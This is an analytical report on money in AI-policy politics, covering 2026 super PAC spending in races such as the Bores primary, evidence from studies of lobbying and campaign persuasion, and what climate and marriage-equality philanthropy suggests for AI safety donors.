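White's finding that 72% of the money went to competitive races does not necessarily contradict the previous one, because White's figure combines AI money with cryptocurrency money and includes close primaries. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

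According to Sledge, the networks held back in the autumn because they had seen how much voters disliked AI and data centres. But a network that wants more allies in both parties could reasonably concentrate on primaries even if voters liked AI. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election.

### The fight over Alex Bores

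The largest contest was the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember and co-author of the RAISE Act, wanted strict rules for AI developers. By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

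Published totals for the race differ widely because they cover different dates and groups. A pre-vote snapshot of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $5.5 million for Bores and $4.17 million against him. Three days after the vote, Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the figures at $19 million and $8 million.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports only about $15 million for Bores, but that figure covers Public First and not allies such as Dream NYC, a super PAC that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, nearly $2 million less than Stan reports. The reporters may have read the filings on different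 dates. The table gives a range where the sources disagree.

| Who spent the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | $13–15 million | Supporting Bores |
| Allied safety groups | $4–6 million | Supporting Bores |
| Leading the Future | $8 million | Opposing Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg | $10 million | Supporting Micah Lasher |

Bores came second to Lasher, another state assemblymember, who won with 39% of the vote. AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, was not part of the AI dispute, but his $10 million made the two sides almost equal, with about $19 million for Bores and $18 million on the other side.

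Leading the Future could call the result a success, because a prominent author of AI regulation lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill might remember the $8 million and decide not to. This effect could be large, but nobody can count the bills that legislators chose not to write.

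But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same agenda as Bores. Leading the Future may have spent $8 million to replace one vote for AI regulation with another. The attacks also drew attention to the subject, as Bores said afterwards, and brought in new donors on the other side. Eliosoff started giving because of Leading the Future's early fundraising. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the June primaries had left candidates who favour AI regulation "far from silenced".

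Public First didn't get what it wanted either, which Kovacevich thought was to show that it could elect a champion of AI regulation. A member who understands AI policy well can do things like draft bills and persuade colleagues as well as vote, so losing Bores may have hurt the safety side more than Lasher's similar promises suggest.

AI money may also have made no difference to who won. Lasher was the favourite and might have beaten Bores by about the same margin if neither network had spent anything. Nobody can tell from a single race in which both sides spent heavily.

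### South Carolina

Among candidates in competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign. The state had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998.

The amount spent to support Graham is uncertain. Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings and $4.8 million in press reports. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff. The press may have counted purchases that had not yet appeared in the filings.

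Andrews' nickname for Graham suggests that ties to data centres had become a liability. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and many Republicans without AI industry backing also lost. Several million dollars wasn't enough for Graham to win in a bad year for her party, and the result doesn't show whether the money gained her a few votes, had no effect or hurt her.

Polling doesn't establish how much AI affected the 2026 elections. In a poll cited in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people named other problems, including government corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the pro-regulation Center for AI Safety, say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results. In an earlier survey of more than 6,000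 people, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that was the model for Leading the Future, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to support candidates who lost.

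A win rate counts every race equally, regardless of how much was spent or how close the race was. Suppose a network gives $100,000 each to 18 candidates in safe seats and spends $4 million on each of two close races, losing both. Its win rate is 90%, but 82% of its money went to the two races it lost, and the 18 winners would have won anyway.

Safe races made up 61% of the contests White tracked across AI and cryptocurrency but received only 18% of the money. Some apparent successes in primaries were also easy. American Mission spent about $1.26 million on two Republicans in Texas, where a candidate who gets less than half the vote faces a runoff. Both won outright, so Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that their races had never been close.

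Giving to safe candidates can still be worthwhile, because a member who wins by 30 points still votes on AI bills and may listen more to groups that helped. But the benefit is then goodwill or access, which a win rate doesn't measure.

The candidates' party explains the general election results better than either network's money does. The table covers only the candidates Gage names, including all three that Leading the Future backed in competitive races but not those it backed who won easily.

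| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First's overall record was better, but it backed more Democrats. In Florida's 25th District, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. Public First also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama. He won the nomination but lost in November, in a district that Republicans had redrawn in their own favour.

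Two groups that campaigned against candidates did better still. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten different candidates lost. Nine were Republicans, in a very good year for Democrats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A swing towards Democrats can't explain his defeat, but one race is weak evidence that the spending caused it.

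### What experiments show about persuading voters

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of money from everything else that happens in an election, which election results alone can't do. A campaign picks some voters at random to receive a visit, call or leaflet and leaves the others alone. Researchers then compare how the two groups voted or plan to vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such field experiments, nine of them new, and estimated that the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

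The study found two exceptions. Campaign contact changed some minds when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. It also had an effect when campaigns reached voters long before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, but that effect faded before election day. Persuasion appeared to work better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

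This evidence makes Graham's loss less surprising. Most voters in a Senate race already know which party they prefer, and millions of dollars in late advertising will move few of them. The evidence also supports the networks' decision to spend mainly on primaries. In Manhattan, Democrats had to choose between candidates with similar views, so advertising was more likely to change votes. But large campaigns for and against the same candidate may cancel each other out.

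The review provides less evidence on television, where super PACs spend much of their money, because most of the experiments tested personal contact, phone calls or mail. The experiments also measured whom people voted for rather than whether they voted, and a campaign that persuades no one might still win a close race by getting more of its supporters to vote.

The advertisements rarely presented AI as a voting issue. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups seldom mentioned their own industries in the Illinois primaries in March. Even if these advertisements had worked, the winners would have had no clear mandate on AI policy.

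### Hard money from AI company staff

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors, and the three largest gave roughly a third of the total. OpenAI staff made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them appeared to work on safety.

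Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic employees. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety bills, received more than $110,000 and won a seat in Congress. These sums are tiny compared with the $27 million that super PACs spent on the Bores race, but a candidate can use direct gifts more effectively. A super PAC is barred from coordinating with the campaign, so it has to guess which message or group of voters the campaign needs. The candidate can spend the money on staff, events or advertising as needs change.

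Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates want money in their own accounts first and super PAC support second. He warned that an outside group can embarrass the candidate it supports, and the candidate can't stop it. Large outside gifts also invite attacks. Bores' opponents accused him of owing favours to billionaires because Public First helped him.

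Candidates also get cheaper airtime. Federal law requires broadcasters to offer candidates their lowest advertising rate in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs have no such right and often pay much more for the same slot.

Direct gifts may also help donors get meetings. Kalla and Broockman tested this in an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members, all of them political donors. It told a random set of offices that the attendees were donors and described them to the rest only as constituents.

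| Who agreed to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 5.5% | 18.8% |

Because the group chose the offices at random, the difference is good evidence that being known as a donor increases access. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since only about a dozen offices offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes, or whether a $3,500 donor gets more access than someone who gave $200. A researcher with useful expertise may get a meeting without donating.

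### Is hard money five times as effective?

Some AI safety donors claim that hard money is about five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. Transformer argues for hard money but gives no such multiple. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, some of whose staff also gave to Bores and Wiener.) Most arguments for hard money compare it with super PAC spending. Cheaper airtime and better control could make a dollar of hard money go two or three times as far as a super PAC's dollar, but that doesn't show how it compares with a dollar given to a group that lobbies.

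To compare hard money with gifts to 501(c)(4)s, a donor needs to know how much a campaign contribution raises a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose $100,000 raises it by one percentage point. Winning one extra seat would then cost $10 million on average. For hard money to be five times as effective, $50 million given to the best 501(c)(4)s would have to achieve no more than that one seat does. This seems unlikely when the alternative winner holds similar views on AI, as Lasher did. If $100,000 instead raises the chance by five points, the extra seat costs $2 million and only has to match what $10 million of lobbying would achieve, which is much easier to believe. No experiment has measured this effect for candidates who care about AI.

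The tax rules also reduce the multiple for donors whose shares have a low cost basis. They can give the shares directly to a 501(c)(4), but a candidate receives only what is left after the donor sells them and pays tax, which is 76.2 cents on the dollar. A fivefold advantage for candidates per dollar received would fall to about 3.8 times per dollar of shares.

The claim is most plausible for an early gift to a little-known candidate in a close primary, where a few staff or the first advertisements might decide whether the campaign survives. It is least plausible for a gift to a well-funded candidate in November. Legal limits keep the amounts small in both cases. Giving the maximum to one candidate in every House race, for both the primary and the general election, would cost a donor about $3 million, which is a lot for an engineer but less than 0.01% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged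 to give away.

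## What do studies of lobbying show about money and policy?

Researchers can't rerun a single campaign or election without the money to see what it changed, so they have tried to estimate its effect by studying many policies, lobbyists and votes at once. They generally find that extra money has a small effect on whether a proposal becomes law, and that blocking a proposal is much easier than passing one.

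### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why donors spent so little if they could buy policy. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while government spending and regulation worth hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that companies still gave little compared with what government policy was worth to them, three decades after the puzzle was first raised. Defence companies and their staff gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. One earlier estimate implied that $192,000 from the sugar industry had saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar given. Companies would rush to give more if such returns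 were common, but 40% of the Fortune 500 had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions came close to the legal limit.

The most likely explanation is that contributions usually buy very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC money and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or was associated with less support for the donor's position. They also compared each House member's votes across years, using votes that mattered to the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994, and found that changes in contributions made no detectable difference.

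"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) concluded that most people give to politics for much the same reasons they give to charity. The average individual gave about $115, which was unlikely to buy a favour. Philanthropists may also give partly for the satisfaction of taking part, so a large budget for AI advocacy is not in itself evidence that advocacy works.

This research covers gifts to candidates before super PACs existed. It offers less evidence about lobbying, on which interest groups spent about $3 billion in 1997 and 1998, ten times what their PACs gave.

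### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) followed 98 federal issues for about four years each. The researchers wanted more typical cases than those in the press, because journalists tend to write about lobbying when it seems to have worked. They sampled organisations from the disclosure reports that lobbying organisations must file, favouring the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue that had crossed his or her desk. The resulting issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002.

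The researchers treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together. Most issues had two sides, one seeking a change and the other defending existing policy. The table shows how often the side with more of each resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% |
| Members | 53% |
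| Lobbying spending | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 47% |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 45% |

None of these results is statistically distinguishable from a coin toss. In a separate test, support from committee leaders and senior agency officials weakly predicted success.

One reason is that rich and poor organisations often work on the same side. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups, who made the campaign look more sympathetic to the public. Opponents also tend to match each other's efforts. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources between the sides.

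Even a campaign with money and no organised opponents can fail. Nearly 100 groups supported the phone tax bill, which passed the House in May 2000 with only two votes against it. The Senate ran out of time, the federal budget surplus disappeared the next year, and the bill died in committee.

These findings don't rule out that money influences policy. Existing policy may already favour groups that lobbied successfully decades ago, and some proposals never reach Congress because nobody can afford to promote them. The data are also more than 20 years old. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have revisited the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to check whether the findings still hold.

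### Passing a law and blocking one

Existing policy stayed in place on almost 70% of the issues after two years and about 60% after four. Opponents need to block a proposal at only one stage of the legislative process, and they can also win by raising doubts about what an untested policy would do.

Baumgartner and colleagues estimated how much a resource advantage helped a side over two years, after adjusting for factors such as support from government officials. They compared a side much poorer than its opponents (at the 20th percentile) with one much richer (at the 80th).

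| Goal | Chance of success for a poorer side | Chance of success for a richer side |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing policy | 76% | 94% |
| Change existing policy | 17% | 32% |

With the advantage, defenders of existing policy succeed 18 percentage points more often, and groups seeking change succeed 15 points more often. That nearly doubles the chances of groups seeking change, but they still fail about two times in three. Some of the difference may arise because groups put more money into fights they expect to win.

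AI safety groups need to change existing policy when they ask Congress for mandatory audits, so a donor should expect most attempts to fail even if the groups have plenty of money. Their position is much easier when they oppose pre-emption, because they are defending existing state laws. The AI industry has the same advantage when it opposes new safety rules. A weak federal compromise would also be hard to strengthen later, because it would then be the existing policy.

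The president's position mattered more than money in this study. When the administration wanted a change, the chance that defenders kept existing policy for two years fell from 88% to 29%. Opponents of pre-emption have done unusually well by that measure, because Congress has still not passed the federal standard that President Trump asked for.

### Small effects and large returns

If lobbying rarely changes the outcome, companies need another reason to pay for it. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found one by studying all 538 energy policies that met set criteria in the 2007–2008 Congress, 45 of which became law. Kang tracked individual policies rather than whole bills because a provision often fails in one bill and passes in another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill, then became law as part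 of the bank bailout.

Lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on each policy, so Kang built a mathematical model in which the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy industries each decide how much to spend, knowing that the others may respond. She chose the version that best matched the industries' actual lobbying and the policies that passed.

Kang estimates that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points on average, or one in 2,000. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to an industry. The coal industry spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and those policies were worth $802 million to it on average, so it needed to change a policy's chance by only 0.036 percentage points to break even. Kang estimates that the average return, after costs, was 137–152%.

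An extra dollar would not necessarily have earned the same return. Kang's model assumes that each industry keeps spending until the last dollar brings in only about a dollar, so the high average comes from the earlier dollars. The estimates also leave out any influence lobbyists have on which policies Congress considers. Kang (2015) points out this possible effect, which could be large, in a summary for the London School of Economics.

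### A worked example, and what breaks it

A donor can use the same reasoning to justify a large budget. Suppose a donor believes that an AI audit law would prevent $10 billion in harm. A $3 million campaign then breaks even if it raises the law's chances of passing by 0.03 percentage points, a change far too small to observe.

Kang's estimates give a rough idea of what $3 million might do in a favourable case, where a single energy coalition lobbies and nobody else does. Spending that amount to support a policy raises its chances by 0.05 percentage points, while spending it to oppose the policy lowers them by 1.19 percentage points.

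| What the donor pays for | Change in the odds | Value at stake | Expected benefit of $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a good law | 0.05 points | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Blocking an equally bad law | 1.19 points | $10 billion | $119 million |
| Passing a law with a 40% chance of doing equal harm | 0.05 points | $2 billion | $1 million |

The third row shows how much the campaign's return depends on the donor being right about the policy. A 60% chance of $10 billion in benefits and a 40% chance of $10 billion in harm give an expected value of $2 billion, at which the campaign loses two-thirds of its money. A law that agencies never enforce, or that Congress soon repeals, would also reduce the benefit.

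The value per dollar also falls as the budget grows. In Kang's model, a supporter's first $66,000 raises the chances by 0.017 points, worth $1.7 million in this example, or about $26 per dollar spent. The remaining $2.93 million adds only 0.033 points, worth $3.3 million, or little more than $1 per dollar spent.

The large gap between supporters and opponents is the least certain part of the calculation. Kang's range for the effect of the opponent's $3 million includes zero, and the gap may disappear in a different version of the model. But a study of the 2009 climate bill also suggests that opponents have an advantage. It found that companies expecting to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

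The calculation also becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If a donor values the law at $1 trillion because it might help prevent a catastrophe, $3 million is worth spending to improve its chances by three in a million. Almost any campaign would pass that test, including one that achieves nothing. The law's value is the same whichever group the donor funds, so a donor comparing groups learns more by asking which is likely to shift the odds most.

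### What connections are worth

Many lobbyists used to work in Congress, and clients could be paying for their expertise or their contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two by looking at lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist lost a powerful contact but still knew as much about policy and procedure.

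LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* reports that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue, an average of $177,000, when that senator left office. Their revenue dropped immediately and stayed low, and the fall was larger if the senator had sat on powerful committees.

This is strong evidence that clients pay for contacts, but it doesn't show that the contacts changed any laws, since clients might overestimate what a meeting can achieve. For a donor hiring lobbyists, it still suggests that part of what an expensive lobbyist offers can be lost after a single election. Kalla and Broockman's experiment also showed that campaign donors can get meetings more easily than other constituents.

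### Do calls and messages from voters work?

Experiments have found larger effects from ordinary voters. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive phone calls from constituents asking them to support a bill. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that legislators who received at least one call were 11–12% more likely to support it. The effect did not depend on the legislator's party or how competitive the district was.

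Bergan had earlier run an experiment with e-mails to legislators in New Hampshire and found that their effect was "substantial", according to the study's conclusion, reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *does grassroots lobbying work* (2009). Legislators may respond partly because they don't know what their voters think. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending plans and sent the local results to a random half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in Washington Monthly.

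Professional lobbying has done worse in similar tests. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found a detectable effect. Legislators can learn something about the next election from a voter's message, but may not from a lobbyist's briefing.

These results give donors some reason to fund organisers who can get constituents to call legislators, particularly about state bills, but they are weaker evidence about Congress. *Writing Your Representatives*, which argues that contacting legislators is a neglected and cost-effective tactic, notes that members of Congress represent many more people and receive more mail than state legislators do. A few calls may stand out when a state bill is obscure, but probably won't when Congress is considering AI pre-emption. Each experiment also covered a particular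 proposal, and legislators with settled views on AI may be harder to persuade.

### Donors without a commercial interest

None of these studies is about AI, and most of the money they cover came from organisations defending their own interests. But donor-funded groups face the same obstacles to passing a law as everyone else, so they should also find it harder to change existing policy than to keep it. Opponents are also likely to respond to their lobbying, especially when a proposal would cost large companies money.

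Kang's 137–152% return does not apply to philanthropy because it measures profit to energy companies, and some of that profit may have come at the expense of taxpayers or competitors. A philanthropist earns no profit from an AI audit law and has to estimate its benefit to everyone else. That benefit could be far larger than any company's gain, or it could be negative.

Donor-funded groups also have different strengths from businesses. In the sample of 98 issues, businesses spent an average of about $1.05 million on lobbying, nearly six times as much as citizens' groups. Businesses had more than twice as many allies in the White House and party leadership, but citizens' groups had more allies among ordinary members of Congress. Citizens' groups could also make a coalition more credible, as they did for the telephone companies. An AI safety group may lose some of that credibility if legislators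 think it speaks for a few rich donors.

Philanthropic money may achieve more on policies that no company would pay to promote. A policy that benefits the public a little and no single industry a lot may have no professional lobby, so the first few staff who work on it could make a real difference. This is a good argument for funding neglected proposals, but a weaker one for funding work on subjects like pre-emption, where many groups are already active.

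### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Companies can sometimes judge their lobbying by whether a new law raised their profits. Donors have no equivalent test, so they can fund an ineffective group for years or drop an effective one after a defeat.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) that the usual methods for evaluating charities don't solve this problem. A food bank can count the people it feeds each day, but an advocacy group may achieve nothing visible for a decade and then succeed within weeks because an election or a crisis changed what was possible.

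Teles and Schmitt's main example compares two campaigns that came to a head in 2010. Supporters of health care reform and supporters of limits on carbon emissions both spent many years and a great deal of money, built broad coalitions and won over some businesses. Congress passed the health care law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. If so, copying the winners' tactics would be a mistake, particularly since opponents learn to counter any tactic that works.

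They also distrust interim goals, because a small early victory can look like progress while it alerts opponents or lets politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem. They recommend that funders support a wide range of groups and strategies, expect most to fail, and judge their grants as a whole over as long a period as possible. They would continue that evaluation after a law passes, because later governments can undo it.

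One radical suggestion is to evaluate advocates instead of individual campaigns. A grantmaker would ask whether a group recruits good people, notices political changes early and adapts after a defeat. It would also need to know whom legislators and other advocates trust, which takes years of contact with the field. It would need more than one opinion, because advocates may judge their rivals too harshly and their friends too generously.

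A funder who judged Encode just after California's SB 1047 was vetoed would have recorded a failure and missed the group's later part in passing SB 53. The group's response to the veto would have been a better basis for deciding whether to renew its grant.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly sees patience as the main lesson of the study of 98 issues, because policy had changed on more of them after four years than after two. At least 62 of those issues attracted lobbying for six years or more. Donors who expect AI to transform society within a few years may not have time for a third or fourth attempt.

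Other evaluators want more structure. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes that funders check each campaign for nine conditions, including favourable timing and effective champions, and use the results alongside expert judgement. Such a checklist makes grantmakers explain their reasoning before they know the outcome, but it can't show what a grant achieved.

In AI policy, a few funders support many of the groups and often know their leaders personally, so a group's reputation among them may reflect friendship or shared beliefs as much as influence on legislators. A grantmaker who relies on reputation should also ask people outside this network, such as congressional aides who have worked with the group and opponents who have negotiated against it.

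## What happened when donors funded other causes at large scale?

Most studies of lobbying follow particular bills or votes for a few years. Histories of whole causes cover decades, so they can show what donors built, which efforts failed and what happened when a large funder left. But each history covers a single case whose outcome has many possible explanations, and participants still disagree about how much the money mattered.

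### Climate: a billion dollars and a failed bill

In 2007 six foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, set out a joint plan for climate philanthropy. ClimateWorks' *Design to Win* (2007) drew on interviews with more than 150 experts, and one of its priorities was a cap on carbon emissions in the United States and Europe. It also called for more funding, but accounts of the target differ. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Designed to Win Climate Policy Fights* reports a proposed rise from $177 million a year to between $525 million and $660 million. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, describes adding $600 million a year to about $200 million.

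Donors responded within a year. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*, Hewlett committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, to help create a new foundation called ClimateWorks. Foundations pledged a total of more than $1.1 billion over five years, or about $220 million a year. Much of the money went abroad, and Gunther (2018) stresses in *The failure of climate philanthropy* that only part of it paid for work on American policy.

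The main goal in the United States was a "cap and trade" law. The government would limit total emissions, issue permits up to that limit, let companies trade them, and lower the limit over time. Environmental groups and large companies formed a coalition, the US Climate Action Partnership, to negotiate the details. Members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to the talks. Separate campaigns worked on public opinion. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80–100 million a year, and Clean Energy Works placed about 200 organisers in 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising.

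The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In July 2010 the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on finding the 60 votes it needed. By then every Republican senator opposed it.

Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the campaign had enough money to compete but spent it badly. It probably had more money than any earlier environmental campaign for a law, although its opponents spent far more. Companies in the coalition could bargain for favourable terms while their trade associations lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no other plan, so they kept making concessions.

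The advertisements promised better jobs and less pollution without explaining how the bill would help a family in a recession. Opponents told families the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Skocpol contrasts the climate campaign with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups. The coalition's local members pressed House Democrats to finish the health care bill when it nearly failed in early 2010, and the climate campaign had no similar network. But the Washington insiders she interviewed dismissed the coalition's efforts, so its importance is partly her own judgement. Teles and Schmitt, who compared the same two campaigns, thought luck might explain most of the difference.

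In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, Eric Pooley defended the climate campaign's strategy and blamed its execution. Pooley had written a book about the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the coalition. He considers the alliance with business the most effective part of the campaign and the main reason the bill passed the House. Campaigners also courted unions, veterans and faith groups, but those alliances proved weak. The campaigners had no time to build a popular movement first, because a favourable president and Congress might not last.

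Joe Romm, a climate writer, argued in another Grist article that the biggest mistake was not using reconciliation, which would have let the bill pass with a simple majority. In March 2009 Reid told the heads of the Environmental Defense Fund and Duke Energy that he might try it, and they talked him out of it. The 60-vote threshold suited Duke's chief executive because it gave companies more control over the bill. If Romm is right, the coalition gave up the bill's best chance of passing, but the Democratic chairman of the Senate Budget Committee also opposed reconciliation, so Reid might have failed anyway.

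Romm best explains the bill's defeat. Local organising might have moved a few Democrats, but it probably couldn't have produced 60 votes once Republicans had turned against the bill. Skocpol better explains why the campaign collapsed so completely, without even a vote on a smaller bill.

### The climate law that came later

Foundations kept funding climate work after 2010. The World's *Foundations International Relations Part II* (2022) reports that by 2012 they and other donors were giving about $450 million a year to limit climate change, with $350 million coming from five foundations. Gunther estimated the total at $600 million to $1.2 billion a year by 2018. Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, argued in Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics* that these funders were so insular that they fell into groupthink. He argued that they favoured renewable energy and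 carbon pricing and neglected other technologies and policies that might have won over more interests.

Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It offered roughly $370 billion, largely in tax credits, for clean power, electric cars and factories, but did not cap emissions. Democrats used reconciliation to pass it in the Senate 51 to 50, with no Republican support.

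Phenomenal World (2025) traces part of the new approach to Democratic foreign policy experts who came to see public investment in climate technology as a way to renew American leadership after the 2016 election. Some environmentalists had preferred investment to carbon pricing since before 2010, but they stayed out of the cap and trade coalition. The large funders can fairly claim to have kept many climate groups going until the next opportunity. It is harder to credit their 2007 plan for the law that passed, since the law took a different approach.

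Part of the law lasted only three years. In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, though it kept support for nuclear power. These changes were in the same tax and budget bill from which the Senate had just removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Congress cut the credits even though much of the new factory investment had gone to Republican districts. The law had passed through reconciliation with 51 votes, and a later majority used the same process to undo parts of it without any votes from the other party.

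### Marriage equality

The campaign for same-sex marriage succeeded with much less money. *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) reviewed its history for Open Philanthropy. The first large foundation grant came in 2001, when the Haas Fund in San Francisco gave $2.5 million to start the organisation Freedom to Marry. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry.

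Several foundations created the Civil Marriage Collaborative in 2004 to pool money and choose which states to fund. The best-known funding total, $153 million, is what its 14 member institutions gave altogether over 11 years, both through the pool and outside it, as Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors also reports. The pool distributed only about $20 million of that. On average, the members gave about $14 million a year, of which less than $2 million went through the pool.

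Other totals are based on different definitions. Evan Wolfson, who founded Freedom to Marry, counts $120 million from private donors. Soskis also reports that the Gill Foundation alone gave more than $300 million to the campaign. Gill belonged to the Collaborative, so its figure can't measure the same thing as the $153 million. It probably includes other gay rights work.

The campaign for same-sex marriage lost repeatedly before it won. In November 2004, voters in eleven states banned same-sex marriage, with an average of 70% supporting the bans. Funders and advocates then met in Denver and agreed to work state by state. They aimed for marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten more, weaker legal recognition in another ten and a change in public opinion in the rest. They planned to seek a national ruling or law only after that.

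In 2008, supporters of same-sex marriage raised $44 million to defeat a ban in California. Their opponents raised $39 million, and the ban passed. Donors then paid for detailed research into why the campaign had lost. The research found that arguments about legal rights failed to persuade many voters, while stories about love and commitment worked better, especially when relatives of gay couples told them. In 2012, supporters raised almost $42 million for four state ballot measures, compared with about $11 million for their opponents, and won all four.

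Donors' money probably helped the campaign for same-sex marriage, but public opinion was already moving in its favor. A national tracking poll first found majority support in August 2010, before most voters had seen the new advertisements. The best evidence for an effect comes from Maine, where funders paid for public education long before the 2012 ballot campaign began. Support there rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011 and stayed at that level until the vote. But opinion was rising across the country in those years, and the evaluators had no similar state without a campaign to compare Maine with.

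Some of the most important steps came from people whom the movement's leading organisations had refused to help. In 1990 three couples in Hawaii asked two leading legal groups to challenge the state's marriage law, and both declined. The couples raised small local donations, hired a lawyer at half his usual rate and won a ruling in 1993 that made marriage a national issue. In 2009 a new group sued over California's ban on same-sex marriage. Tim Gill, the movement's largest donor, called the plan naive, and nine gay rights groups opposed it publicly. Hollywood donors paid for the case instead, and it restored same-sex marriage there in 2013.

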